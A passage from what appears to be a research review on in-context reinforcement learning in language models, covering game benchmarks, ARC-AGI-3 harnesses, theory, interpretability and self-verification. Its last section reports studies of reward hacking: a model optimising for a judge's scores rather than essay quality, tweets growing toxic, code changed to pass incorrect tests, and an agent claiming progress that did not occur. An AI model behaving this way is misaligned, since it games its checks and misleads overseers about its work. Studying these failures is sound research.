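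This resembles a suffix failure in a bandit, where a player abandons the best arm after some bad luck. But GemForge involves no luck, so a pair that fails once will always fail. Opus 5's mistake was to draw a conclusion about combinations it had never tried.

The trial with scores of 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 contains a similar mistake. The agent had tried to fuse jade with opal and got slag, and EvoTest's prompt for the fifth episode included an instruction never to fuse second-tier or third-tier gems. Li and colleagues use this case to explain why raw records can be better than rules, since the original evidence can be re-examined, but they acknowledge that one case can't establish this. The timing also weakens the explanation, because the score had already been 83 for two episodes before EvoTest wrote that prompt. Over all three trials, Opus 5 also did poorly on GemForge with raw records,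 with an average best score of 17.4, while Kimi K3 reached 81.8 with EvoTest, the method that seemed to hold Opus 5 back.

In Haunted Inn, the player assigns arriving guests to eight rooms and has to discover three taboos. Three or more actors in the inn cause hauntings in all the actors' rooms, an actor next to a scholar causes hauntings in both rooms, and nobody carrying a lantern can stay in the room with the mirror. A haunting starts a panic that empties every connected occupied room, so the player also has a credit assignment problem. When five guests flee, only one of them may have been in the wrong place. The player can find out which by placing a few guests at a time and leaving empty rooms between them.

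In one trial, Opus 5 had correctly noted the rules about scholars and lanterns, but gave each guest whatever room was safe at that moment. When the last actor arrived, no safe room was left. Opus 5 wrote that it needed to "reserve buffer positions proactively", and in the next episode it kept the flexible rooms for guests with fewer options. Its score rose from 100 to 115 out of 200. The guests were also different, so the higher score is weak evidence of improvement, but the revised plan shows that Opus 5 had understood its mistake.

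### The comparison with people

Li and colleagues had 21 to 30 college students play each game without AI tools or programs. They report that the top human players beat every agent, with an average best score of 84.3 against 81.8 for Opus 5 in Claude Code. The human figure uses the highest scorer in each game, so it combines the results of up to 20 people and doesn't show how any one person did across the whole benchmark. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 25 people will be about two standard deviations above average. The agents' figure, by contrast, is the average of three trials.

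The appendix gives the results for all participants:

| Players | Best score | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Best five in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |
| All participants | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |

The average participant did far worse than most of the agents. GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode was the only configuration with a lower best score. Even the best person in each game had a lower average score than Opus 5 in Claude Code. The students may not have tried their hardest in every game. For example, the two highest-scoring players of Model Auditor had almost stopped testing the machine by the fourth episode. Still, the results don't support the idea that people in general learn these games better than current models.

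The paper also argues that people explore more than agents. In the fixed games, consecutive episodes had an average similarity of 0.54 for people and 0.66 for agents, where 1 means the same actions in the same order. After a drop in score, people set a new personal record in the next episode 33% of the time (13 of 39 cases), compared with 22% for agents (52 of 238). The second difference could easily be chance. It is also a difference between the top three people in each game, whom the researchers had selected for their high peaks, and Opus 5 under the six simple methods, one of which has no memory. Nobody measured how varied play was for an average student or for Opus 5 in Claude Code.

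### Words as well as scores

Agents in Learn2Play Bench receive a score after each episode, but they also read a description of what every action did. An agent that reads that jade and opal turned into slag learns something about the game even without a score. The raw records contain both the scores and the descriptions, and Li and colleagues did not try removing or falsifying the scores.

The benchmark therefore shows that models can learn from experience in an unfamiliar game, but not how much of that learning depends on reward. Observation and reward are harder to separate here than in programming tasks, because when a king rejects a dish, the player learns both something about the king and how well it did. An experimenter could still investigate the role of reward by keeping all the descriptions and shuffling the final scores between episodes. If the models improved about as much as before,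 they would be learning how the game works mostly from the text. That would be consistent with Kwon and colleagues' finding that false rewards hardly affected improvement on programs and simulated science. Scores should matter more in games where the descriptions don't reveal which of several successful plans is worth most.

### ARC-AGI-3

The best-known test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small visual puzzle games without instructions that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). It isn't told what the objects are or what the goal is, and it gets no partial rewards. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs for each level with the number needed by people playing the game for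 the first time. An agent gets 100% if it finishes every level of every game in no more actions than the human baseline.

Unlike Learn2Play Bench, ARC-AGI-3 measures learning during the agent's first encounter with a game. The agent carries what it works out on one level to the next, and every wasted action counts against it. Li and colleagues object that the results also depend on how well a model handles visual information, which is why they used text.

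The launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), described the benchmark as the only unsaturated one for general agentic intelligence as of March, when the best verified score was 0.51%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had raised that to 7.8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported the next record, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize's latest results, from November, list GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Several smaller models released in the autumn still scored below 6%.

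The highest scores depend on what the model can keep in its context. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to write. An alternative, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. These are the scores of the same models under both, with the figures for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

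| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the standard harness, at 81.2%. The adapter also cut the cost of testing GPT-6 Astra at high effort from about $40,700 to $18,800, because the model kept its earlier reasoning and didn't have to repeat it.

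OpenAI had noticed in July that GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action under the official harness of the time, as described in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model solved all six levels of one game when it could keep and condense its reasoning. At that time, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the game's first level. ARC Prize replied that it uses the same setup for every company so that the comparison is fair.

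Both the model and the harness made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score, so the title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. Tripling GPT-5.6 Sol's score would bring it to about 23% on the semi-private games, or 40% on the public ones, while Astra came close to 100% with the same kind of help.

More elaborate harnesses have also achieved near-perfect scores with older models, but on the public games, which developers can study in advance. NVIDIA (2026) reports raising Opus 5's score from about 30% to 100%. Zeng and colleagues reached 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, partly by rerunning any game with a score below 80 and keeping the better result. Their harness has the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against all the steps so far, and use it to plan. This resembles In-Context Policy Iteration,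 with two differences. The model writes one program instead of predicting every step separately, and the program can be tested against every recorded step, including those that earned nothing.

Smaller systems can also learn new games by experimenting. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that ran an open model with 176 billion parameters on a single graphics card, without internet access. It scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard. Nobody trained the weights on the test games, although one version switched after six hours to weights from earlier reinforcement learning. The agents learned about each game by trying a few actions at a time and saving their findings in files, including the hypotheses they had ruled out.

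## Theory and measurements inside the network

Agents that learn new games often take notes, write programs and reason at length between moves, so their improvement is weak evidence of what the network can do by itself. The stronger hypothesis about in-context reinforcement learning (ICRL) is that the network runs a learning algorithm on its context in a single pass from input to output. Some researchers have trained networks to do this, and others have looked for signs of it inside ordinary language models.

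### Training on records of learning

Laskin and colleagues call their method algorithm distillation. They first ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch on many separate tasks, recording all its observations, actions and rewards as it improved from beginner to expert level. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict each action from the preceding part of the record.

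Play improves over the course of each record, so the network has to predict improvement. A context that covers several episodes shows how good the learner was at that point, and the learner's next actions tend to be slightly better. When the trained network plays a new task, its own actions and rewards fill the context, and it keeps producing the slightly better actions it predicts would come next.

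In one test, the player had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a room of 81 squares. There are 81² = 6,561 such tasks, and fewer than 2,000 appeared in training. With its weights fixed, the network learned to play almost optimally on tasks that were mostly absent from training. After training on bandits whose rewards came mostly from odd-numbered arms, it also did nearly as well as the confidence-bound rule UCB on bandits that favoured even-numbered arms.

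A network trained only on expert play mostly failed to learn new tasks. Given mediocre play in its context, it stayed at about that level, while the distilled network improved until it was nearly optimal. The context also had to be long enough to show improvement, and near-optimal learning required a context of two to four episodes.

### Training to name the best action

In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to predict the best action in a task from some past interactions with that task. They could work out the best action because they had created the task. Their method did not need records of improvement. They call the resulting model a decision-pretrained transformer (DPT).

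On five-armed bandits, the DPT explored about as well as UCB without being trained to explore, because its predictions reflected its uncertainty. Suppose A is the best arm in 70% of the training bandits that could have produced a certain history, and B is the best in the other 30%. The network minimises its training error by giving A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If software draws the next action from these probabilities, the player tries B 30% of the time, and less often as evidence for A accumulates. This is posterior sampling, in which a player picks a possible version of the task in proportion to its probability and acts as if it were the true one.

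Lee and colleagues proved that a DPT with slightly modified training behaves exactly like posterior sampling, provided that it has learned its training distribution perfectly. They also bounded its expected regret over K episodes of H steps, in tasks with S states and A actions:

regret ≤ Õ(C · H^{3/2} · S · √(AK)),

where Õ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and C is a limit on how much more common any task is in testing than in training. Total regret grows only with the square root of K, so the average per episode approaches zero. But if a test task could never have occurred in training, no finite C exists and the guarantee disappears.

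### From special training to ordinary language models

*Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) gives a general framework that includes the DPT as a special case. In this framework, one algorithm collects experience, and an expert supplies the actions that the network learns to predict. Ordinary language models learn mostly from text, and most text is finished work without the failed drafts and their scores. This may keep them from learning to improve in context. The transformer trained on expert play had rewards in its context, but it didn't learn to improve from training data that contained no improvement.

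Ordinary language models may have acquired the same ability, because some text records improvement, such as the log of a long debugging session, and reinforcement learning on tasks with many retries might teach something similar. But algorithm distillation and the DPT show only that a network with fixed weights can have this ability, and Lee and colleagues left open what this implies for existing language models.

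### Attention as a policy gradient

Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, argue that attention could provide the mechanism. An attention head takes a weighted sum of information from earlier tokens. If the weights rose with the scores in the prompt, the head would pull the model's internal state towards its most successful attempts.

This resembles REINFORCE, an algorithm that changes a model's weights θ to make well-rewarded answers more likely:

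θ ← θ + (η/N) Σ (r_i − b) ∇ log π_θ(y_i | x).

Here x is the prompt, y_i is one of N sampled answers, r_i is its reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and η is the step size. The gradient, ∇ log π_θ(y_i | x), is the direction of change that makes answer y_i more likely.

Kaneko and Baldwin construct an attention layer that leaves θ alone and moves the internal state h instead:

h_new = h + (η/N) Σ r_i y_i,

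where y_i now stands for a vector that represents the answer. Suppose that two answers have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and scores of 0.9 and 0.1, with η = 1. The state moves by (0.45, 0.05). If we subtract the average score of 0.5 first, it moves by (0.2, −0.2), towards the good answer and away from the bad one. The match with REINFORCE is exact only with this subtraction, and only if the output layer compares the state directly with the answer vectors.

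Without the subtraction, even the bad answer pulls the state towards itself. The same is true in the version with softmax attention, the kind that real models use, because softmax weights are always positive. At a temperature of 1, the two answers would get weights of 0.69 and 0.31. A model with this mechanism would therefore favour both answers over any that aren't in the prompt, which fits the finding that models tend to repeat even their worst attempts.

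The proof also assumes a single attention layer and puts each answer and its score into one vector. In a deployed model, an answer covers many tokens, the score has separate tokens, and dozens of layers process them. Kaneko and Baldwin present their construction as evidence that a transformer could work this way, and use experiments to test whether real models do something similar.

### Testing the theory on real models

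Five open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, each received eight of their own outputs with scores. On tasks based on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the rank correlation between an output's score and the change in its log-probability ranged from 0.52 to 0.74. However, the prompts listed the outputs from lowest to highest score, and models often favour whatever comes last, so the order may explain part of the correlation.

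When the researchers shuffled the scores, the correlation fell to about zero, and they conclude that the models were following the numbers. This is right if they compared the changes in probability with the true scores. If they used the shuffled scores that the models saw, a model that followed the numbers would have kept a high correlation, so a result near zero would mean that the models were not following them. The paper doesn't make clear which scores they used.

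A simpler control supports their conclusion. On tasks based on DROP, a reading test, the correlation averaged 0.63 with scores in the prompt and 0.06 without them. Over ten rounds, performance on a scale from 0 to 1 rose by 0.19 with scores and 0.02 without. Scores therefore accounted for nearly all the improvement here, unlike in the programming and ScienceWorld experiments, where models improved about as much without them.

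Kaneko and Baldwin also identified attention heads that followed the scores, including 31 of the 640 heads they counted in Llama 3 70B. Across the five models, halving the output of these heads weakened the correlation between scores and probability changes by 31% to 42%, while halving the output of random heads weakened it by at most 4%. This is causal evidence that the heads help link scores to the probabilities of old outputs. The experiment did not measure whether new outputs got worse.

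In another test, they compared the effect of the scored prompt with that of one real REINFORCE step on the same eight outputs. The average cosine similarity between the two sets of probability changes was 0.55, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. This doesn't by itself show that the scores had an effect, because the similarity would also be positive if both methods simply made most of the eight outputs more likely.

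### A layer that estimates values

Attention can also estimate how good an action is. Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026), in *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, analyse a single attention layer without softmax. Its context contains M examples, each with a vector x_i that describes a state and an action, and the value y_i of that action under optimal play. After training on many tasks, the layer estimates the value of a new pair x_q as

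Q̂(x_q) = x_qᵀ Γ⁻¹ (1/M) Σ y_i x_i,

where the matrix Γ corrects for how the descriptions vary. With enough training data, this is close to ordinary linear regression. The bound on the squared error has one term that shrinks as 1/M and another that shrinks as 1/N², where N is the number of examples in each training context.

However, the examples contain optimal values rather than raw rewards. These values already account for the long-term consequences of each action, so the layer does not have to perform the credit assignment that makes reinforcement learning hard.

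The experiments used an old, small model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, on a task of deciding when to charge a battery and when to use it. With two examples of optimal play in its prompt, the model fell 43% short of the best possible reward over 15 steps, hardly better than random play at 46%. Fine-tuning its weights on optimal play cut the shortfall to 15%. But on five-step tasks, the fine-tuned model's shortfall rose from about 3% to about 20% when the examples in its prompt came from random play. It apparently relied on imitating good play and was much worse at working out good actions from the rewards of bad play.

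### Temporal-difference errors

A learner that receives only rewards has to build up its values gradually. Many algorithms do this with the temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between the value the learner expected from an action and what it now expects after seeing the result:

δ = r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

The learner took action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in state s′, and γ discounts later rewards. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, it then corrects its estimate by a fraction α of the error:

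Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ.

Suppose that a player values going left at 4. It goes left, earns nothing, and reaches a room where it values the best action at 6. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1,

δ = 0 + 0.99 × 6 − 4 = 1.94,

and the value of going left rises to 4 + 0.1 × 1.94 = 4.194. The error is positive although the move earned nothing, because it led somewhere better than expected. Over many such steps, credit passes from a reward back to the actions that made it possible.

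### Looking for these errors in Llama 3

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, searched for TD errors inside Llama 3 70B, which nobody had specially trained for their tasks. They used three:

- In a two-step game, the model chose left or right twice per episode and then received points. It played 30 episodes, with random choices in the first seven.
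- In a 5 × 5 grid, the model read the moves and rewards of a Q-learning agent and predicted the agent's next move.
- In a word sequence, each word stood for a point in a hidden network of 15 points, and the model predicted the next word as the sequence wandered from point to neighbouring point. This task had no rewards.

The larger model did much better than chance in the two-step game, but the version with 8 billion parameters did not. Q-learning described the larger model's choices far better than a rule that repeats frequent actions, so copying alone can't explain them. In the grid, the model predicted moves better with true rewards than with random ones. Reversing the signs of the rewards had less effect than removing them, perhaps because a reversed reward still distinguishes the goal from everywhere else.

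At each token, every layer of Llama 3 70B produces 8,192 numbers, and a single number usually helps represent many different things. To separate these things, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite the 8,192 numbers as a combination of features and then reconstruct the original numbers from those features. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each set of numbers with only a few features. The researchers hoped that each feature would then represent one thing.

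Demircan and colleagues compared the features with the TD errors of a Q-learning program. For the word sequence, they used a program that learns which points tend to follow each point over a longer span. They then switched off the best-matching features while the model was running.

| Task | Correlation with TD error | Effect of switching off the features |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step game | 0.58 | Fewer points, choices less like Q-learning |
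| Grid | At least 0.75 (four features) | Clearly worse predictions of the agent's moves |
| Word sequence | 0.60 | Accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9% |

The fall in the last row is large given that even a perfect predictor would score only 25%, since the next word is always one of four equally likely neighbours. In the first two tasks, switching off the features least related to the TD error had little effect.

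This is stronger evidence than a correlation alone, because changing the features changed what the model did. It still doesn't establish that the model updates values by the formula above. A correlation of 0.58 accounts for about a third of the variation in the feature, and the researchers chose the best match from all 80 layers. Something related, such as a general signal that the last move went well, could produce a similar match. The least related features are a weak comparison, because they may have had nothing to do with the task. A better comparison would use features that are just as active and useful for the task but don't follow the TD error.

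The result for the word sequence also complicates the interpretation. If a similar signal appears without rewards, it may reflect a general ability to learn what follows what, which the model applies to rewards as well as to other text.

### Attention to rewards

Song and colleagues tested whether attention heads in Qwen3-32B respond to rewards. They took five earlier passages for each of 100 creative writing tasks and randomly gave each passage a reward of 1 or 10. For each head, they measured how much the attention to a passage changed from when all the rewards were 1, and correlated this change with the reward. Of the 2,048 heads in the last 32 layers, 597 (29.1%) had a statistically significant correlation, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Of these, 249 attended more to passages with high rewards and 348 to passages with low rewards.

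Because the rewards were random, the quality of the passages can't explain the pattern, so the reward numbers must have affected the attention. But with 500 observations per head, a correlation of only 0.09 is statistically significant, even though the reward then explains less than 1% of the variation in a head's attention. Song and colleagues report how many heads had significant correlations but not how strong those correlations were.

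Even a strong correlation would not show that these heads affect the model's behaviour. Later layers may not use the information a head draws from a passage, or other heads may cancel it out. A head that attends to a bad passage could help the model avoid that passage's faults or lead it to copy them. Testing this would require switching the heads off and comparing the passages the model then wrote, which the researchers did not do.

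### When a model registers a reward but hardly uses it

A network can represent a reward accurately while other influences largely determine its choice. Suppose a model's prior gives option A a probability of 88% and option B 12%. The rewards in the prompt favour B, and the network represents them correctly, but they raise the log-odds of B by only 0.2, which moves its probability from 12% to 14%. A researcher could read the reward from the network accurately and show, by switching off the right feature, that it affects the choice, but the effect would be hard to notice from the model's play alone.

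This may be why false rewards changed so little in the experiments on programs and simulated science, where the model could also rely on its training and on the earlier attempts. In the two-step game, Llama 3 had little to rely on except the points. If this is right, the main weakness in the programming and science tasks is that models give the reward too little weight, even though they can read it. Training may be able to correct this, since algorithm distillation produced a network that kept improving on mediocre play instead of repeating it.

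Finding an agent's reward features is therefore not enough to predict whether the agent will learn from rewards or be misled by false ones.

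## Feedback from a checker and feedback from the model itself

Rewards can help or mislead an agent, depending partly on where they come from. A game engine that counts points, or a program that checks a plan, always applies its own criterion correctly. The win-or-lose score in the Werewolf study, for example, came from the rules of the game. A language model that grades its own work can accept a bad answer, which ends the search too early, or reject a good one and go on to something worse. In Song and colleagues' Game of 24, the step scores came from a second copy of the model that was playing.

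### GPT-4 as its own checker

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared feedback from a checker with feedback from the model itself. They tested GPT-4 on 100 problems in each of four tasks: the Game of 24; graph colouring, where the model colours the points of a network so that no two connected points match; Blocksworld, where it plans how to restack blocks; and Mystery Blocksworld, which is Blocksworld with the names disguised.

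Either GPT-4 or an exact program checked each answer. After a rejection, GPT-4 tried again with all its earlier answers and the criticism in its prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In a third condition, bare retries, GPT-4 received only the original prompt each time, until the exact program accepted an answer.

| Task | One answer | Self-critique | Exact checker, verdict only | Exact checker, first error named | 15 bare retries | 25 bare retries |
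|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

Self-critique helped only in Blocksworld. In a separate test of its checking, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings, so in the full system it would usually discard a correct answer and keep trying. It judged 72.4% of all the colourings correctly, but because 76.4% of the colourings were wrong, rejecting every one would have been more accurate.

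GPT-4 was better at judging answers to the Game of 24, where it rejected 21% of correct answers and accepted 10% of wrong ones. But most answers to a hard task are wrong, so most of the answers it accepts could be wrong too. When GPT-4 played the game itself, 5 in 100 of its first answers were right. If the same error rates held for its first answers, it would accept about 4 of the 5 right ones and 10 of the 95 wrong ones.

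These results are for a model from 2023, and later models have checked plans much better. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, told Gemini 1.5 Pro to go through its plan one action at a time, check whether each action was allowed, and write down the resulting state. Its accuracy on Blocksworld rose from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when it combined five checks by voting, compared with 91.5% with an exact checker. The instructions mattered a great deal. On a version with more blocks, a prompt without the rules and the step-by-step procedure raised accuracy only from 56.1% to 57.5%. Training helps too. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes small models that became much more accurate at checking their own solutions.

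### Learning or more attempts

Bare retries under an exact checker serve as both best-of-N and a no-memory control. Stechly and colleagues found that a record of past failures did about as well over 15 attempts when it contained only verdicts. It was 8 points ahead of bare retries on the Game of 24, 8 points behind on Blocksworld, and within 2 points on the other tasks. With 100 problems per task, such differences have a standard error of up to about 7 points. The record is also expensive. If each failed attempt adds L tokens to the prompt, then over N attempts the model has to read an extra

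L(0 + 1 + … + (N − 1)) = L · N(N − 1)/2

tokens, which is 105L for 15 attempts. Bare retries add none, so the 25-retry column may be the fairer comparison.

Blocksworld is an exception. GPT-4 solved 87% of the problems when the checker named the first faulty action, compared with 68% with bare retries, a difference too large to be chance. The model did learn from its failures here, but it learned from a description of the error, which contains much more information than a reward. The same kind of description did not help in Mystery Blocksworld, perhaps because the disguised names kept GPT-4 from using what it knew about blocks.

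Stechly and colleagues concluded that the model mainly supplied guesses for the checker to sort. But accuracy could also be the same with and without a record if the feedback raises it and seeing the failed attempt lowers it by a similar amount.

Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, separated these effects using Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. They fixed one failed proof for each theorem, varied what the prompt revealed about it, and drew four new proofs per condition. These are the numbers of theorems with at least one correct proof:

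| What the prompt contained | Qwen3.6-27B, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Only an instruction to write a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| Also a notice that an earlier attempt failed | 33 | 35 |
| Notice and the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Notice, failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| Notice, failed proof and an unrelated error message | 26 | 16 |
| Notice and a failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

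Both models did much worse when they saw their own failed proof. DeepSeek-Prover copied it in 61% of its new attempts and Qwen in 17%, while a failed proof of a different theorem did little harm. Kwon and colleagues measured the same tendency to repeat old attempts in programming. Adding the correct error message brought Qwen back only to about the level of a fresh attempt. An unrelated message helped much less, so Qwen must have used the correct message's content. The improvement came mostly from 50 theorems whose failed proofs used an obsolete version of Lean's language, which an error message easily exposes.

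Over 64 attempts, Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of runs with its failed proofs and their errors in the prompt, and in 62.8% when it retried without them. With only 11 theorems, that difference could be due to chance. DeepSeek-Prover succeeded in 24.5% of runs with this material in the prompt and 75.3% without it, a difference that chance could not explain.

Qwen had its extended reasoning switched off in these tests. The closest recent comparison for a model that reasons before it answers uses railway puzzles. In *Seeing Is Not Planning*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6.1 Terra lay all the missing track on a board before a simulator ran the trains. The model had five attempts at each of 180 puzzles, and the researchers ran every condition three times. It solved 36.5% with fresh retries, 36.1% when told only that it had failed, and 39.6% when shown images of the failed run. With an equal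 budget of 40,000 tokens per puzzle, it solved 40.6% with fresh retries and 39.1% with images, a difference well within the noise.

Terra did use the images. In 175 of 417 cases, its first revision removed the fault it had seen, while a fresh retry did so in 70. However, 132 of those 175 layouts failed somewhere else, because moving one train's track often put it in another train's way.

Two things limit this result. The prompt kept Terra's earlier answers but not its earlier reasoning, and preserving reasoning made a very large difference on ARC-AGI-3. The study also included a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which went on to solve 42% of the hardest puzzles it had failed at first, compared with 5% for Terra, but the researchers did not compare Sol's repairs with fresh retries.

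In all of these tasks, the model knows the rules from the start, so it loses little useful information by starting over. In Learn2Play Bench, the model learns the rules mainly from records of earlier episodes, and models without those records did not improve. Retrying from scratch is therefore a strong alternative for puzzles and proofs but a much weaker one for unfamiliar games.

### A reward made from the model's own answers

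Many questions have no exact checker. Jiang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *TR-ICRL*, build a substitute reward out of agreement among the model's own answers. Their system works as follows:

1. The software finds questions similar to the one it has to answer, without their solutions.
2. The model answers the first of these eight times, and the software treats the most common answer as correct.
3. Each attempt receives a message that it was right or wrong, depending on whether it matches.
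4. The model writes feedback on each attempt. The question, attempt, message and feedback stay in that attempt's context, which makes eight parallel contexts.
5. After repeating this with up to ten similar questions, the model answers the original question once in each context, and the most common answer wins.

Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 7.9% to 18.8% on the 2024 AIME competition and from 34.8% to 55.3% on the easier AMC. The paper reports the AIME gain as 137.59%, which is correct in relative terms but amounts to about three problems out of 30. Part of the gain may come from the final vote, since voting often raises accuracy without any learning. With a fixed token budget, one round of the method scored 53.0% on AMC, compared with 43.4% for best-of-16 and 55.4% for Reflexion.

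The substitute reward treats the model's most common answer as correct. On AIME, that answer was right only 16.6% of the time, yet 71.7% of the right-or-wrong messages were accurate. For example, suppose the correct answer is 12 and the model's eight answers are 7, 7, 7, 3, 5, 9, 20 and 31. The software wrongly marks the three 7s as right but correctly rejects the other five answers, so 62.5% of its messages are accurate.

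Jiang and colleagues call this a "lucky reward" and use it to explain why the method works on hard problems. The explanation is weak. If the software rejected every answer, a model that solves about 8% of the problems would receive accurate messages about 92% of the time but learn nothing about which answers to prefer. The software's errors are also especially harmful because it accepts the model's most common wrong answer. If one of the eight answers had been 12, the software would have rejected it.

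A test with false rewards gives a better idea of how much the messages matter. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, accuracy stayed between 70% and 71.5% with the normal messages and mostly below 69% with false ones. Both were above the baseline, which was about 61%, judging by the reported gain. Correct messages helped, but much of the improvement remained with false ones, as in Kwon and colleagues' experiments. More rounds did not always help. Another model, Qwen3-8B, fell below its baseline on AMC after six rounds and again after ten, which the researchers attribute to clutter in its context.

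### Higher scores and better work

A score can rise because the work has improved, or because the work has come to suit the score. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, writes J(π) for the true quality of a policy's work and Ĵ(π) for its average score. The gap between them is

g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π).

A gap between Ĵ and J does no harm by itself. A judge who gives every essay two points too many still ranks them correctly, and a writer who follows that judge's scores will improve. The gap becomes harmful when a change raises Ĵ without raising J, which researchers call reward hacking. In one of Wahi's examples, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that passed a model judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The system's job was to find defects, and its precision at that did not change.

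*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's scores can diverge from human scores without any change to the model's weights. A model rewrote each of 23 college application essays five times, while a second copy of the model scored every version from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. Three human readers also scored each version using the same criteria, and no reader saw more than one version of the same essay.

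When GPT-3.5 both wrote and judged the essays, the scores it gave rose well above the human ones. In the last round, the human scores fell while the model's stayed high. Human readers saw steady improvement only in grammar and punctuation. A third copy of GPT-3.5, which read each essay without the earlier versions and comments, gave scores close to the human ones, so using a model as the judge can't by itself explain the inflated scores.

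The gap was clear when the writer and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. It was not statistically significant when one saw three rounds and the other saw one. Pan and colleagues suspect that two copies of the model with the same history misread the criteria in the same way. GPT-4 also scored its essays too generously, but human readers thought the essays improved in later versions, so its gap was closer to the harmless kind.

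A score can also measure one thing accurately but leave out something else that matters. Pan and colleagues describe a concurrent study by another team, *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, in which a model revised tweets to attract more engagement from simulated readers, and the tweets became more toxic. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) found that reflecting on low rewards led models to meet the literal requirements of a task but not its purpose more often than single attempts did.

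Even a program that runs tests can mislead a model if the tests are wrong. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately mixed incorrect tests with correct ones. In their example, a model writes a correct program, sees it fail an incorrect test, and changes it to pass. The new program fails most of the hidden tests. They observed such changes in both open and proprietary models, and training on similar cases made them less common. A failed test is much more specific than a score because it includes the output that the program was supposed to produce. An incorrect test therefore amounts to a wrong instruction, which would explain why it can mislead a model even though false scores were found to hardly affect programming.

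Selection can inflate a score even when every measurement is correct. Suppose 20 prompts each solve exactly half of all tasks, and a developer tries each on 50 of them and keeps the best. The winner will score about 63% by luck alone. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) defines this inflation as the score on the tasks used for selection minus the accuracy on tasks held back. Model judges have the same problem. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge tuned to agree with human labels agreed far more often on the small set used for tuning than on the full set.

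A more capable judge helps only if it can see evidence of whether the work succeeded. In a small pilot experiment in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), an agent repeatedly revised work whose success depended on simulated users it could not observe. The agent reported an improvement in all 54 rounds, but in 56% of them the users' response stayed the same or got worse. A strong model judge read the work, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, but 44% of the changes it accepted made things worse. On another task, where the work itself showed whether it had succeeded, the same judge did not mistake failure for progress.

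The agent did much better when the simulated users' response determined which changes were kept. It averaged 113.0 when it also received the measurements and 110.0 when it received only the verdict. These averages are close, as one would expect if the feedback helped mainly by rejecting bad changes.
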